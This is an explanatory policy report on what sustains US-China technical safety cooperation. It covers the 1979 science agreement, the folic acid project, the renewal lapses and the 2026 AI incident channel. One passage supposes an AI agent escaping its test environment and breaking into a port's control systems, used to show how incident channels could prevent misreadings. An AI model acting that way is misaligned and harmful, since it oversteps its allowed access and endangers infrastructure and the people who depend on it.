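# What sustains technical safety cooperation between rival powers developing advanced AI

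## What technical safety cooperation between rivals means

Technical safety cooperation is work between specialists of two states to prevent accidents, or harm that both states would suffer. The specialists may be virologists who exchange influenza samples, engineers who compare notes on reactor safety or, more recently, people who test AI models. Rival states do this work while fighting a tariff war or competing for the same technology, and officials on either side can usually find a reason to stop it. The United States and China have cooperated in this way since 1979, when they signed a science and technology agreement that came to cover health, energy, nuclear safety and many other fields.

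The question of what sustains such work became urgent in September 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments now have to build these arrangements while racing each other in AI, and their record in older fields is some of the best evidence on what might last.

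### What counts as safety cooperation

Arms control limits the weapons a state may hold or use, and usually lets each side check the other's compliance. Safety cooperation can make weapons safer without limiting them. The standard example is the permissive action link, or PAL, a device that blocks the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union gave up no warheads in return, but the United States gained a lower chance that an accident or a rogue officer would start a war. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible: both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

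The boundary between technical safety cooperation and arms control is blurred. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear tests. This was technical work between rivals, but its purpose was to make arms control possible.

Trade deals also differ from safety cooperation because each side gives something up in exchange for something else, and can withhold it as leverage. Safety information is poorly suited to this kind of bargaining, since a warning delayed by a month of haggling is useless. The Chinese foreign ministry's September statement listed a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction and the AI dialogue and incident channel under separate items, and mentioned a planned memorandum on military crisis communication outside the numbered list. Negotiators also kept chip export controls out of the American proposal for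 incident alerts, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Yet the same officials handle both trade and AI. The two governments held their first AI dialogue of 2026 within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Ordinary academic collaboration is much larger than any of this. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries, on AI safety as on other subjects. But these researchers choose their own topics and publish when they have results. They have no obligation to send something to each other's governments by a deadline, as they might with a virus sample. Bucknall and colleagues use "technical cooperation" broadly enough to include academic and company research. A narrower sense that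 excludes such research is more useful for asking what lasts, because a finished paper, unlike a warning system, needs no upkeep.

Sustaining cooperation means maintaining a channel, a standing arrangement through which named bodies on both sides exchange information, materials or staff. The bodies need to be named because a promise at a summit is of little use until somebody knows whom to call. How much a channel demands of each side depends on what they exchange through it. Bucknall and colleagues call it coordination when parties affirm a common view and then act separately, and collaboration when they do a job together. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed a joint statement on AI in Seoul in 2024, and the American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise. A warning about an incident demands fairly little,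 because each government can then deal with the problem at home.

Channels also differ in who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, while Track 2 talks are between non-officials, such as scholars and former officials, who can explore an idea without committing a government to it. From 2014 to 2020, a Stanford University centre ran a Track 2 programme with Chinese nuclear experts on subjects including security against nuclear terrorism. Brandt and Hecker recount in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (2023) that the programme grew out of long acquaintance between scientists in the two countries.

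Track 2 talks can outlast official ones. In July 2026 NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, helped hold a track 2 dialogue at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. The US and Chinese governments had opened the centre together ten years earlier, but their official engagement on nuclear security had since broken down. The track 2 label is a little loose here, since one of the hosts was the Chinese state body that runs the centre. People who meet like this stay acquainted and keep up with each other's thinking, but they cannot order a laboratory to release a sample or a company to hand over its logs.

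### The bodies on each side

A handful of organisations recur in the history of US-China cooperation and in the AI talks.

| Field | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The 1979 agreement | State Department; White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Public health | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC) | Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) |
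| AI evaluation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Several institutes, with no exact counterpart |
| AI talks of 2026 | Treasury Department | The trade negotiating team |

The paired institutions do not correspond exactly. The State Department negotiates and oversees American science agreements but runs no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, the White House science office is responsible for carrying out the agreement on the American side, and its counterpart is China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Technical agencies carry out most of the cooperation. For example, the US CDC began helping Chinese health authorities in the 1980s, long before China had its own CDC.

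The mismatch is wider in AI. CAISI, which tests AI models and works on standards for them, belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in June 2025. China had no official national body of this kind in January 2025, though several Chinese institutions were doing similar work, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). The next month a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent them abroad. Bucknall and colleagues mention that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed. An American evaluator could therefore approach several institutions in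 Beijing, but it is not obvious which of them could commit the Chinese government to anything.

Diplomats and science officials handled an earlier round of talks in Geneva in 2024, but trade negotiators now do most of the coordinating. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this is because the trade teams meet often and are one of the steadier channels between the two governments.

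### Why rivals want it, and why they refuse

Some harms cross borders no matter what either government does. A new influenza strain that emerges in one country can soon reach the other, and the laboratory that isolates it first holds material that vaccine makers elsewhere need. RAND expects AI to create similar problems, including the spread of dangerous biotechnology and large accidents in AI systems that the world economy has come to depend on. A government facing such risks benefits from its rival's good safety practices, even if it wants the rival to fail at everything else.

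The other motive is the fear that someone will mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the control system of a Chinese port. The port's engineers see an intrusion from American servers but cannot tell whether it was deliberate. If their superiors have no way to ask the Americans, or no reason to believe the answer, they have to prepare for an attack, and American officials who notice those preparations will start some of their own. Bessent had something like this in mind when he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

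A communication channel lets a government explain an incident sooner, but it cannot make the explanation credible, because a government that had launched an attack would also call it an accident. Credibility most likely has to come from earlier dealings. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes roughly this case for regular talks between Washington and Beijing. The history of permissive action links gives it some support. RAND notes that past contact between experts helped the United States share the technology with the Soviet Union, and that a lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, although circumstances otherwise favoured it.

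However, a good deal of AI safety knowledge is dual-use, meaning it also helps a competitor or an attacker. Developers use human ratings to train models away from harmful answers, but RAND notes that the same technique can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model can hack can also be used to train it to hack. Even research into how models work internally, done largely for safety, has in a few cases inspired cheaper and more efficient designs. Joint work can also give a rival access to sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, which could require that country to describe the infrastructure to its rival in some detail.

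One reply is that Chinese researchers are good enough to find most of this out for themselves. RAND concedes part of the point but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. American critics of past cooperation can also cite a Congressional Research Service report that in 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came out of projects under the 1979 agreement and brought no commercial benefit to the United States. The figure is weaker evidence about safety work than it looks, because the agreement also covered openly commercial fields and the count does not separate them.

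Cooperation also lends the other side legitimacy. A government that runs a joint safety project with a rival treats that rival as a responsible owner of the technology, which is awkward while it is trying to deny the rival that same technology. Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026) that, about two weeks before the September summit, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. The suspicion is mutual. In July, Asia Times described Chinese state media and commentators who thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was pulling ahead, and who expected still tighter controls on Chinese AI. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either government worries about the other's standing rather than its own domestic audience.

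The last worry is that cooperation creates false reassurance. RAND warns that if the United States shares the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI, Chinese organisations may move faster. American policymakers once declined to give PALs to Pakistan because they feared that firmer control over launch would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the total risk. Similarly, a military might put AI systems into service because they are slightly safer, even though they are still unreliable. Bucknall and colleagues consider deliberate deception, in which a partner hides a flaw in a jointly built verification tool and then uses it to fake compliance. States could also be falsely reassured by signing an agreement and assuming that it works.

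### Three tests of survival

Saying that a channel has survived can mean three things, each requiring different evidence. The channel is in force if its text is legally valid, which anyone can check from the dates and signatures. It is active if people are doing the work, such as exchanging samples, staffing posts and holding meetings that produce something. It is useful in a crisis if the right information reaches someone who can act on it in time.

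Legal force does not guarantee much activity. According to the Congressional Research Service, even supporters of the 1979 agreement say it guides cooperation without requiring any, so both governments could comply fully while their agencies did nothing. Activity does not depend on official standing either, since nuclear experts without it still meet outside Beijing. Usefulness in a crisis is the hardest of the three to judge, because crises are rare and a new channel has no record.

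COVID-19 tested an older arrangement, the 1979 agreement between the United States and China. The two governments had extended it in June 2018, so it was in force when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019. By then the US CDC had cut its team in China from as many as ten American specialists to three. Also in 2019, China cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Most of the remaining American health staff left China soon after the first reports of the virus. Travel restrictions and a breakdown in communication then kept American and Chinese specialists from working together as they had in earlier outbreaks. A larger American team might not have changed much, since China was already restricting the export of biological samples.

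## How the 1979 science and technology agreement works

The 1979 agreement itself commits the two governments to very little. It provides a framework for cooperation and leaves most of the commitments to later documents that American agencies sign with their Chinese counterparts. Those documents explain much of why some cooperation lasts and some stops.

### Origins and legal status

The agreement began as Cold War strategy. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, wanted closer ties with China to weaken the Soviet Union, and the administration thought a technologically stronger China would be a better counterweight. In July 1978 Carter sent his science adviser, Frank Press, to Beijing with the heads of several American science agencies. According to *From Collaboration to Controversy* (DeMarco, 2024), a history that draws on American and German archives, most of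 the delegates had other motives. Richard Atkinson, who ran the National Science Foundation, told DeMarco that they simply believed scientific cooperation was good.

China wanted foreign technology to modernise its economy, but it could buy much of that in Europe, so it delayed cooperation until Washington recognised the People's Republic on 1 January 1979. That day Chinese officials sent a draft that closely followed China's recent agreements with France and West Germany. The Americans replied two days later with a longer version. Chinese negotiators objected to its passages on intellectual property, which had no basis in Chinese law at the time, and questioned its guidelines on who should pay. Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed on 31 January, leaving both subjects mostly to later accords. DeMarco thinks the real bargaining moved into the sub-agreements, where it has stayed, partly because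 China wanted uniform agreements with all its partners.

The 1979 agreement is an executive agreement under American law, so it did not need the Senate vote that a treaty requires. A president can join such an agreement quickly and can also let it expire without asking Congress. Carter kept Congress out of the preparations because he feared leaks and the strength of Taiwan's supporters. Congress held its first major hearings in May and June 1979, months after the signing.

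Congress has mostly asked for information about the agreement. A defence act for the 2003 fiscal year required reports every two years on what China gained from it, and Congress repealed that requirement in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service. One of these reports, the US State Department's *United States–China Science and Technology Cooperation* (2006), found no direct evidence that the agreement had helped China's military. However, the department oversaw the agreement it was assessing, and the intelligence agencies' assessment was classified.

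The agreement ranks low in China too. *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), an article on the Chinese intellectual property law blog China IPR, says that a ministry probably negotiated the latest version, and that the agreement ranks below Chinese laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. If the agreement conflicts with those laws or regulations, they prevail.

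### The framework and the joint commission

The original text, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979), has eleven short articles. Article 2 lists seven fields, including health, energy and the environment, and allows the two sides to add others. Article 3 lists activities that cooperation "may include", such as exchanges of scientists and joint research. The firmest commitment is in Article 7, where each government promises to use its "best efforts" to let the other's people and equipment in and out promptly, and to provide access to institutions, data and materials. This commitment covers only joint activities under the agreement, which Article 6 makes subject to each country's own laws.

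The agreement has no budget. Under Article 5, the two sides agree on how to split costs, and every activity depends on whether funds are available.

Article 10 creates a joint commission to plan and oversee the work. Each government names a co-chair and members. The commission should ordinarily meet once a year, alternating between the two countries, but by 2006 it customarily met every two years. The heads of the White House science office and China's science ministry usually lead the two sides. The State Department acknowledged in 2006 that the commission "has no permanent existence" outside its meetings. Its membership also varies greatly from one meeting to the next.

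Two less senior officials, called executive secretaries, handle much of the upkeep. They direct the science cooperation offices at the State Department and China's Ministry of Science and Technology. In the years between commission meetings, they and their staff review each protocol, look for problems and work out any changes to the text. The channel therefore depends on small offices, and in April 2025 China IPR noted press reports that the State Department planned to close its own.

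The agreement lasts five years at a time, and both governments must agree to extend it. The 1979 text has no procedure for leaving early, so the simplest way to leave is to let the term expire.

### Agency protocols and projects

An agency protocol is an agreement between matching agencies that covers one field. The *Accord Implementing Cooperation in High Energy Physics* (1979), reproduced in full by the American Presidency Project, is an early example that shows how much the agencies decide for themselves. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger and Vice Premier Fang Yi signed it at the White House just before Carter and Deng signed the agreement it was supposed to implement.

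The physics accord has its own committee, which draws up a list of joint activities each year and reports to the joint commission. The participants settle costs and other obligations case by case. Either side can leave on six months' written notice, but activities already under way may continue. Whoever receives information is responsible for how they use it, and the sender does not guarantee that it is fit for any purpose. This clause would suit safety work particularly well, because a laboratory is more likely to pass on a preliminary result if it doesn't have to vouch for it.

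Many protocols have annexes that define particular projects. If a project involves posting staff abroad, the physics accord also requires the host and home institutions to exchange letters about funding and other details.

| Layer | Who signs | Who pays | Who owns results | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework agreement | The two governments | Each side as agreed, if it has funds | An intellectual property annex has set the rules since 1991 | The term runs out |
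| Joint commission | No separate signature; Article 10 creates it | No budget in the agreement | Not applicable | It lapses between meetings |
| Agency protocol | Matching agencies | The agencies, as they agree | Many protocols adopt the annex's rules | Usually after five years, or on notice |
| Annex or project | The agencies or institutions involved | Decided project by project | The participants, within those rules | The work is finished or one side stops |

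Published counts of the protocols differ widely. The National Academies' mid-1980s list, *Protocols and Memoranda of Understanding Under the U.S.-PRC Agreement*, has 25 signed agreements, a few of which had already expired. The State Department counted more than 26 active protocols and over 60 annexes in 2006. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service estimated 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements. But Zhang (2024), in *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars*, puts the number of protocols at nearly 100, and other writers put it at more than 100.

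The larger figures seem to include everything signed since 1979, while the smaller ones cover what was active at the time. Agencies often let a protocol lapse when its projects are complete, so the gap between the two totals grows. Different authors may also call the same document an annex, a sub-agreement or a protocol. Congress may not have a complete set, since the Congressional Research Service suggested that members could require the State Department to hand over all the sub-agreements. The best figure for recent protocols is about 30.

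### Who owns the results

The physics accord left ownership rules to be proposed later by experts on copyright and inventions, whom the two sides would appoint. The framework got its own intellectual property annex only in 1991, after long negotiations, and agencies then copied the annex into many of their protocols.

The annex required the two sides to share rights fairly, but this conflicted with Chinese rules on importing technology. Under those rules, an improvement to an imported technology belonged to whoever made the improvement. China IPR argues that for work done in China, this meant the Chinese side. The foreign supplier was also liable if the technology infringed someone else's rights. The State Council had issued these rules, so the science ministry could not set them aside by signing an agreement with the Americans.

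Negotiators worked around the problem in September 2018 with a new annex, excerpted in the USC US-China Institute's *Intellectual Property Amendment to U.S.-China Science and Technology Protocol* (2018). The annex requires each government to ensure that the other side can obtain the rights allocated to it, and neither government's rules on licensing foreign technology may prevent this. Visiting researchers can negotiate their share of anything they create. Each government also gets a free worldwide licence to translate, copy and distribute publications that come directly from the cooperation. Each government's own law still determines how it divides rights with its own researchers.

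China revised its import rules in March 2019, a year after the United States challenged them at the World Trade Organization. China IPR still sees a loophole in the text signed in December 2024. The English version makes cooperation subject to "laws and regulations", but the Chinese version uses a word for a lower grade of rule, which could allow officials to bring back the old ownership terms without going to the State Council. China IPR cites no case of officials doing this.

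Ownership matters most for work that leads to a product, such as a vaccine or a new testing method, which might have commercial value to divide. It matters less for a warning about an accident, which has no such value.

### The folic acid project

The best-known success under the agreement concerned neural tube defects, malformations of the brain and spine, such as spina bifida, that arise early in pregnancy. American scientists had suspected since the 1960s that a shortage of folate, a B vitamin, might contribute to these defects. In 1983 Godfrey Oakley of the US CDC met Yan Renying, a professor of obstetrics at Beijing Medical University, at a conference in Beijing. Yan had been studying infant deaths in nearby villages and found that neural tube defects caused many of them. According to China Focus' *Preventing Spina Bifida*, their joint research showed that the defects were about ten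 times as common in China as in the West.

The framework already named health as a field for cooperation, and in June 1979 the US health department, which includes the CDC, had signed a health protocol with China's Ministry of Public Health. That protocol expired in June 1984, and the two sides were still negotiating an extension when the National Academies compiled their list. The CDC was also negotiating its own memorandum with a Chinese centre for preventive medicine. Yan and Oakley's collaboration evidently continued despite these gaps, since it ran until 1995. Staff at both institutions wanted the work done, and that seems to have mattered more than whether formal agreements were in place.

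In the last and largest study, from 1993 to 1995, the US CDC and Beijing Medical University evaluated a public health campaign in a northern region of China, where neural tube defects were common, and a southern region, where they were rarer. Health workers asked women to take a daily pill containing 400 micrograms of folic acid from their premarital medical examination until the end of the third month of pregnancy. The CDC named R. J. Berry as lead author and Zhu Li as the leading researcher on the Chinese side.

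*Prevention of neural-tube defects with folic acid in China* (1999) reports outcomes for 130,142 women who took folic acid at some point before or during pregnancy and 117,689 who did not. The researchers found 102 neural tube defects among the pregnancies of women who took it and 173 among the others. These totals understate the effect in the north because they combine two regions with very different risks and include women who started too late.

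| Region | Defects per 1,000 pregnancies, no folic acid | Defects per 1,000 pregnancies, folic acid around conception |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| South | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Northern women who took the pills more than 80 per cent of the time had 85 per cent less risk than those who took none, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 62 to 94 per cent. In the south the reduction was 41 per cent.

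The researchers compared women who took the pills with women who did not, rather than assigning them at random, although the study is sometimes called a trial. Women who followed the advice may have been healthier or better fed to begin with. The northern result is so large that this is unlikely to explain most of it. The southern estimate is much less certain, with a confidence interval of 3 to 64 per cent.

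The 1993–1995 round of the folic acid project cost about $1 million a year, according to China Focus, and the whole project cost more than 200 million yuan, or roughly $27 million. The American side brought money and epidemiologists, while China had a large population at high risk and a workforce that could be trained at low cost. Ownership was easy to settle because folic acid is an ordinary vitamin and the researchers published their findings in a medical journal for anyone to use. China's health ministry made the pills free at community health centres in 2009.

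### What happens under strain

Because the agreement is layered, one part can stop while the others continue. A protocol on hydroelectric power expired in August 1984, and the two sides had no plans to renew it. That year they extended their protocols on high energy physics, measurement standards, atmospheric science and marine science for another five years.

Under Article 11, the end of the framework does not affect the validity or duration of the accords made under it, but agencies wrote some of those accords to last only as long as the framework does. The framework expired on 26 October 2017, and three months later the two governments revived it with a six-month extension backdated to 27 October. The extension, published in the US State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), also had to extend the accords that shared the framework's end date. A protocol with its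 own end date is less vulnerable to a dispute over the framework.

Agencies also have their own reasons to continue cooperating, whether or not they care about the diplomatic relationship. The US State Department's *Implementation of Agreement between the United States and China* (2016) describes these reasons by agency for 2014 and 2015. American and Chinese nuclear regulators were both preparing for the first reactors of a new design, the AP1000. Three American inspectors each spent three months in China, at the Sanmen construction site and a regional office of the Chinese regulator, and one Chinese official worked temporarily at the American regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration wanted access to Chinese factories that exported food and medicine to the United States, and the Agriculture Department wanted Chinese plant genetic material for breeding new crops.

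American agencies at first paid more attention to Chinese priorities than to American needs, according to a 1987 review by the White House science office that DeMarco quotes.

This kind of cooperation is fairly cheap to administer. On average, eight agencies each spent 11 per cent of the salaries of 90 employees on it, or roughly the pay of ten full-time staff. An official who wants to protect a project can often find that much in an existing budget.

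The same arrangement makes every project depend on its agency's budget. The two governments jointly funded a $150 million clean energy research centre founded in 2009, but the framework does not require such spending. An agency can also stop paying while the agreement remains in force. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes such a case. Soon after the governments renewed the agreement, new guidance barred researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health from sharing that money with foreign collaborators.

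The joint commission is not much help in an emergency. After meeting in April 2004, it planned its next meeting for October 2006, and it has no permanent staff to respond between meetings. The executive secretaries can talk sooner, but their job is to review programmes, and neither can order a health agency to release its data.

The most serious gap for safety work is that neither side has to share bad news. Article 8 covers only information from joint activities, which "may be made available" to scientists around the world, so it does not cover an outbreak or laboratory accident outside a joint project. If one side withholds something the other thinks it was promised, the 1979 text has no procedure for settling the dispute and no penalty. Chinese researchers in the folic acid project helped publish an unflattering rate of birth defects, but they had years to do it, and China stood to gain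 from the cure. Officials facing a new outbreak have to decide within days whether to share the news, often before they know whom it will embarrass.

Article 5 allows an accord to set out "procedures to be followed", so two agencies could agree to a stricter rule, such as a duty to report certain events to each other within a fixed number of hours. Chinese law would still override that duty in China, and if the agencies copied the exit clause of the physics accord, either could withdraw on six months' notice.

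## How the agreement was renewed, interrupted and narrowed

The 1979 agreement ends every five years unless both governments choose to continue it. For most of its history they renewed it almost automatically, and DeMarco describes the renewals as formalities that did not change the text. But since 2017 they have let it expire five times. They revived it each time, and the latest version, from December 2024, excludes AI.

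### How the expiry date works

The need to renew the agreement helps its opponents, because they only have to stop officials from signing an extension. To end a permanent agreement, they would have to persuade a president to withdraw. They also know the expiry date years in advance and can time their letters to it.

The renewal date gives leverage to whichever government wants the text changed, as long as the other wants to keep the agreement. The United States has used this leverage twice. It obtained the new intellectual property annex in 2018 and, according to CSIS, sought the three main changes of 2024. China had more reason to settle because it attaches more importance to the agreement. Deborah Seligsohn, a political scientist and former American science counsellor in China, explained why in Science|Business' *US extends science and technology agreement with China* (2023): "The Chinese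 see all science as coming under these umbrella agreements." That includes university research, which American officials never thought the agreement governed.

Officials have often missed the deadline. Doing so has little formal consequence because the governments can sign an extension late and backdate it.

### Renewals up to 2018

The agreement briefly lapsed after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, according to Science|Business, although DeMarco mentions no interruption before 2016. In January 2011, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and China's science minister, Wan Gang, extended it again in a room where officials had once planned wars. Holdren thought the setting apt, according to the White House's *U.S., China Extend Science and Technology Agreement*.

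In 2016, the governments started to extend the agreement for short periods while they negotiated over intellectual property. They signed two protocols in the summer of 2018. The State Department's *Protocol between the United States of America and China extending the Agreement* (2018), signed in June, extended the agreement only until 26 August. The State Department's *Protocol Between the United States of America and China Amending and Extending* (2018) renewed it for five years. The two sides signed this second protocol on 17 and 22 September and backdated it to 27 August. The Congressional Research Service gives 27 June 2018 as the date of the last extension before 2024, but the five-year renewal was signed later.

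| Agreement expired | Both sides had signed an extension by | Days between | New term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2017 | 31 January 2018 | 97 | Six months |
| Late April 2018 | 27 June 2018 | About 60 | To 26 August 2018 |
| 26 August 2018 | 22 September 2018 | 27 | Five years |
| 27 August 2023 | 31 August 2023 | 4 | Six months, then six more |
| 27 August 2024 | 13 December 2024 | 108 | Five years |

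The first three gaps occurred during a trade dispute in President Trump's first term and attracted little attention. The gaps of 2023 and 2024 were different because by then a group in Congress wanted the agreement to end permanently.

### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, two months before the agreement's five-year term ended, ten House Republicans wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, urging him not to renew it. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on China, led the group. DefenseScoop's *Urged by House Republicans, the Pentagon and other agencies are assessing whether* (2023) reported that by July the Pentagon had joined other agencies in reviewing the agreement. By the deadline, the State Department had neither drafted new terms nor received permission to negotiate them. In late August, one of its officials said that a six-month extension would keep the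 agreement in force "while we seek authority to undertake negotiations" and did not commit the United States to a longer renewal.

Even that extension was signed late, after the agreement had expired on 27 August. Two days after the expiry, a State Department spokesperson confirmed the lapse and hoped to backdate the extension, according to *US–China Scientific Collaboration Agreement in Limbo* (McKenzie, 2023). The two governments signed on 31 August, according to the library record of the text, *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023).

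The United States and China extended the agreement for another six months in February 2024, but the talks stalled over the personal safety of researchers and over reciprocity, as Razdan reported in *Landmark US-China science deal's renewal hinges on personal safety, reciprocity concerns*. The agreement expired again on 27 August 2024, and this time no immediate extension followed. On 9 September the House passed a bill that would have required the State Department to send Congress the full text of any renewal, with a justification and a risk assessment, at least 15 days before it took effect. In October an American official described the talks as productive but would not say whether the governments had already renewed in secret, according to The Washington Times (2024). On 13 December the two governments signed a protocol in Beijing that amended the agreement and extended it for five years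 from 27 August 2024, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

The agreement lapsed twice, for four days in August 2023 and for 108 days from 27 August to 13 December 2024. Sources differ on which lapse they report. The American Institute of Physics's *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* gives August 2023, while the Congressional Research Service and Caixin Global's *Decades-Old Research Pact Survives China-U.S. Tensions* (2025) give August 2024. The governments probably backdated the extension that ended the first lapse, since two six-month terms counted from 27 August 2023 finish exactly when the agreement next expired. The second lapse was the serious one, because although the December protocol also covered that gap retroactively on paper, nobody planning a project in October could have relied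 on it.

These 108 days probably did little immediate damage. Caroline Wagner, who studies scientific collaboration at Ohio State University, told McKenzie during the 2023 lapse that existing projects would most likely carry on, since scientists don't need a government agreement to work together and many have never heard of this one. Ownership rights under the intellectual property annex outlive the agreement, but the agency accords tied to the framework's end date expired with it. Wagner worried more about the long-term effect on Chinese scientists, who might conclude that the United States no longer wanted to cooperate.

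### The arguments over renewal

The main argument against renewal was that China's military benefits from civilian research. In the letter (Office of Rep. Elise Stefanik, 2023), the ten members cited a 2018 project in which the American and Chinese weather agencies planned to launch instrument-carrying balloons to study the atmosphere. A few years later China flew what they called similar balloons over American military sites. They also objected to joint work on analysing satellite and drone images of farmland, which helps farmers irrigate but might also help an army. Both concerns stemmed from China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry.

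The balloon example is weaker than it sounds, because the signers wrote only that the partnerships "could have developed" technologies that China later used against the United States. They pointed to a resemblance but gave no evidence that anything had passed from the weather project to the military. The Biden administration maintained that the agreement had transferred no dual-use technology. In June 2024, members of the House Select Committee on the CCP rejected this claim and asked the US patent office for the number of government-funded patents with a Chinese inventor since 2010, and for any links between those inventors and China's military, according to the committee's *Moolenaar, Colleagues Demand Admin Show Congress the Data on Tech Transfer* (2024). The request suggests that they did not have the evidence to settle the dispute.

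In August 2023, more than a thousand scientists signed a letter to President Biden in favour of renewal, organised by the Stanford physicists Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson. The signers accepted that some research needs protection, but argued that universities generally publish fundamental research openly, so there is little to protect. Critics replied that even basic research could serve China's security goals, noting, for example, that President Xi had linked self-reliance in agricultural technology to national security. But if better harvests count as a military gain, almost no research is safe to share, including research that protects Americans.

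DeMarco replies differently, arguing that the agreement was never what controlled sensitive technology. In the 1980s American agencies and a committee of Western allies decided what could be exported to China, and the agreement hardly changed as those export rules loosened. A government worried about a particular technology can restrict it directly and keep the agreement. Holdren, who was to advise the administration on the renegotiation, similarly suggested that the United States could track its joint projects more closely without China's consent.

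The second complaint was about unequal access. In April 2023, China closed parts of CNKI, its main portal for academic papers, to foreign scholars. A 2021 data security law had already made Chinese data harder to work with. Student exchange was also lopsided. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 124,000 graduate students from China were in the United States in 2023, while only 469 American students were reportedly in China. The U.S. House bill, the *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2024*, added that China had restricted American researchers despite its commitments under the agreement.

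Supporters of renewal mostly accepted these facts and drew the opposite conclusion. Among countries that report research spending to the OECD, China had risen from seventh to second between 1991 and 2021, so access to its laboratories and patient records was more valuable than before. Ending the agreement would not reopen any databases. Seligsohn saw the renegotiation as a chance to fix the access problem for both countries, since Chinese scholars also had trouble reaching American government and academic websites. The Committee of 100 (2023), whose chairman had been US ambassador to China and commerce secretary, asked Biden to renew the agreement for a full five years.

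Both camps probably overstated what was at stake. CSIS notes that joint American and Chinese publications have fallen since 2018. The agreement was in force for nearly all of that time, so it cannot do much by itself to keep research going. It is also hard to believe that the agreement was a major source of China's military strength. Seligsohn's point about how Beijing interprets the agreement seems to me the better reason to keep it, because Chinese officials could treat its end as a signal to stop university projects they had no other reason to support.

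Congress was also divided over ending the agreement. The House bill described scientific cooperation with China as potentially "a useful tool of United States foreign policy" and called for better protection of researchers and better access to China. Much of this went into the new text, although the bill had not become law when the governments signed. This did not satisfy opponents of the agreement such as John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as chairman, who called the December renewal an attempt to constrain the next administration. That administration could still leave the agreement almost unused.

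### What changed in December 2024

The new agreement covers only work between the two governments. The 1979 text also encouraged contacts between universities and other institutions, which was unusual for an American science agreement. The new agreement supports basic research in fields such as weather, oceanography and geology, and American officials said it would help their agencies with tsunami warnings, influenza data, air quality and pest control, according to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*.

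The same officials said the agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies, the US government's label for fields it considers strategically important. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, lists AI, semiconductors and quantum computing among these technologies. Lan defends the renewal as a stabilising step but reports that people in the industry saw the restrictions as severe.

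The new protection for researchers is an article saying that neither side "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten" anyone over joint work, or stop them from leaving the country. The Americans wanted it because they feared for scholars doing fieldwork in China. CSIS also quotes the preceding article's promise of "best efforts" on entry and exit, but that sentence appeared almost word for word in the 1979 agreement. The new article uses "should" rather than the "shall" of the older promise, so it looks more like a statement of expected conduct than a firm obligation.

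A new annex on data calls for transparency and reciprocity. It gives agencies a way to exchange government data but does not require them to. China's data security law remains in force, and VOA noted that the agreement left unclear what protection an American researcher would have after taking Chinese data out of the country.

The agreement now has a general procedure for disputes, and either government can cancel a project if the other acts in bad faith. Before 2024 the agreement had a procedure only for intellectual property disputes, which could go to binding arbitration if both sides agreed. A US agency that wants to start a project must first satisfy the State Department and then pass a wider review led by the White House. Han and Razdan report in *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years with 'guardrails' for researchers* that the review also covers cooperation already under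 way. The review lets several offices stop a project, and an official at any of them may find it safer to refuse.

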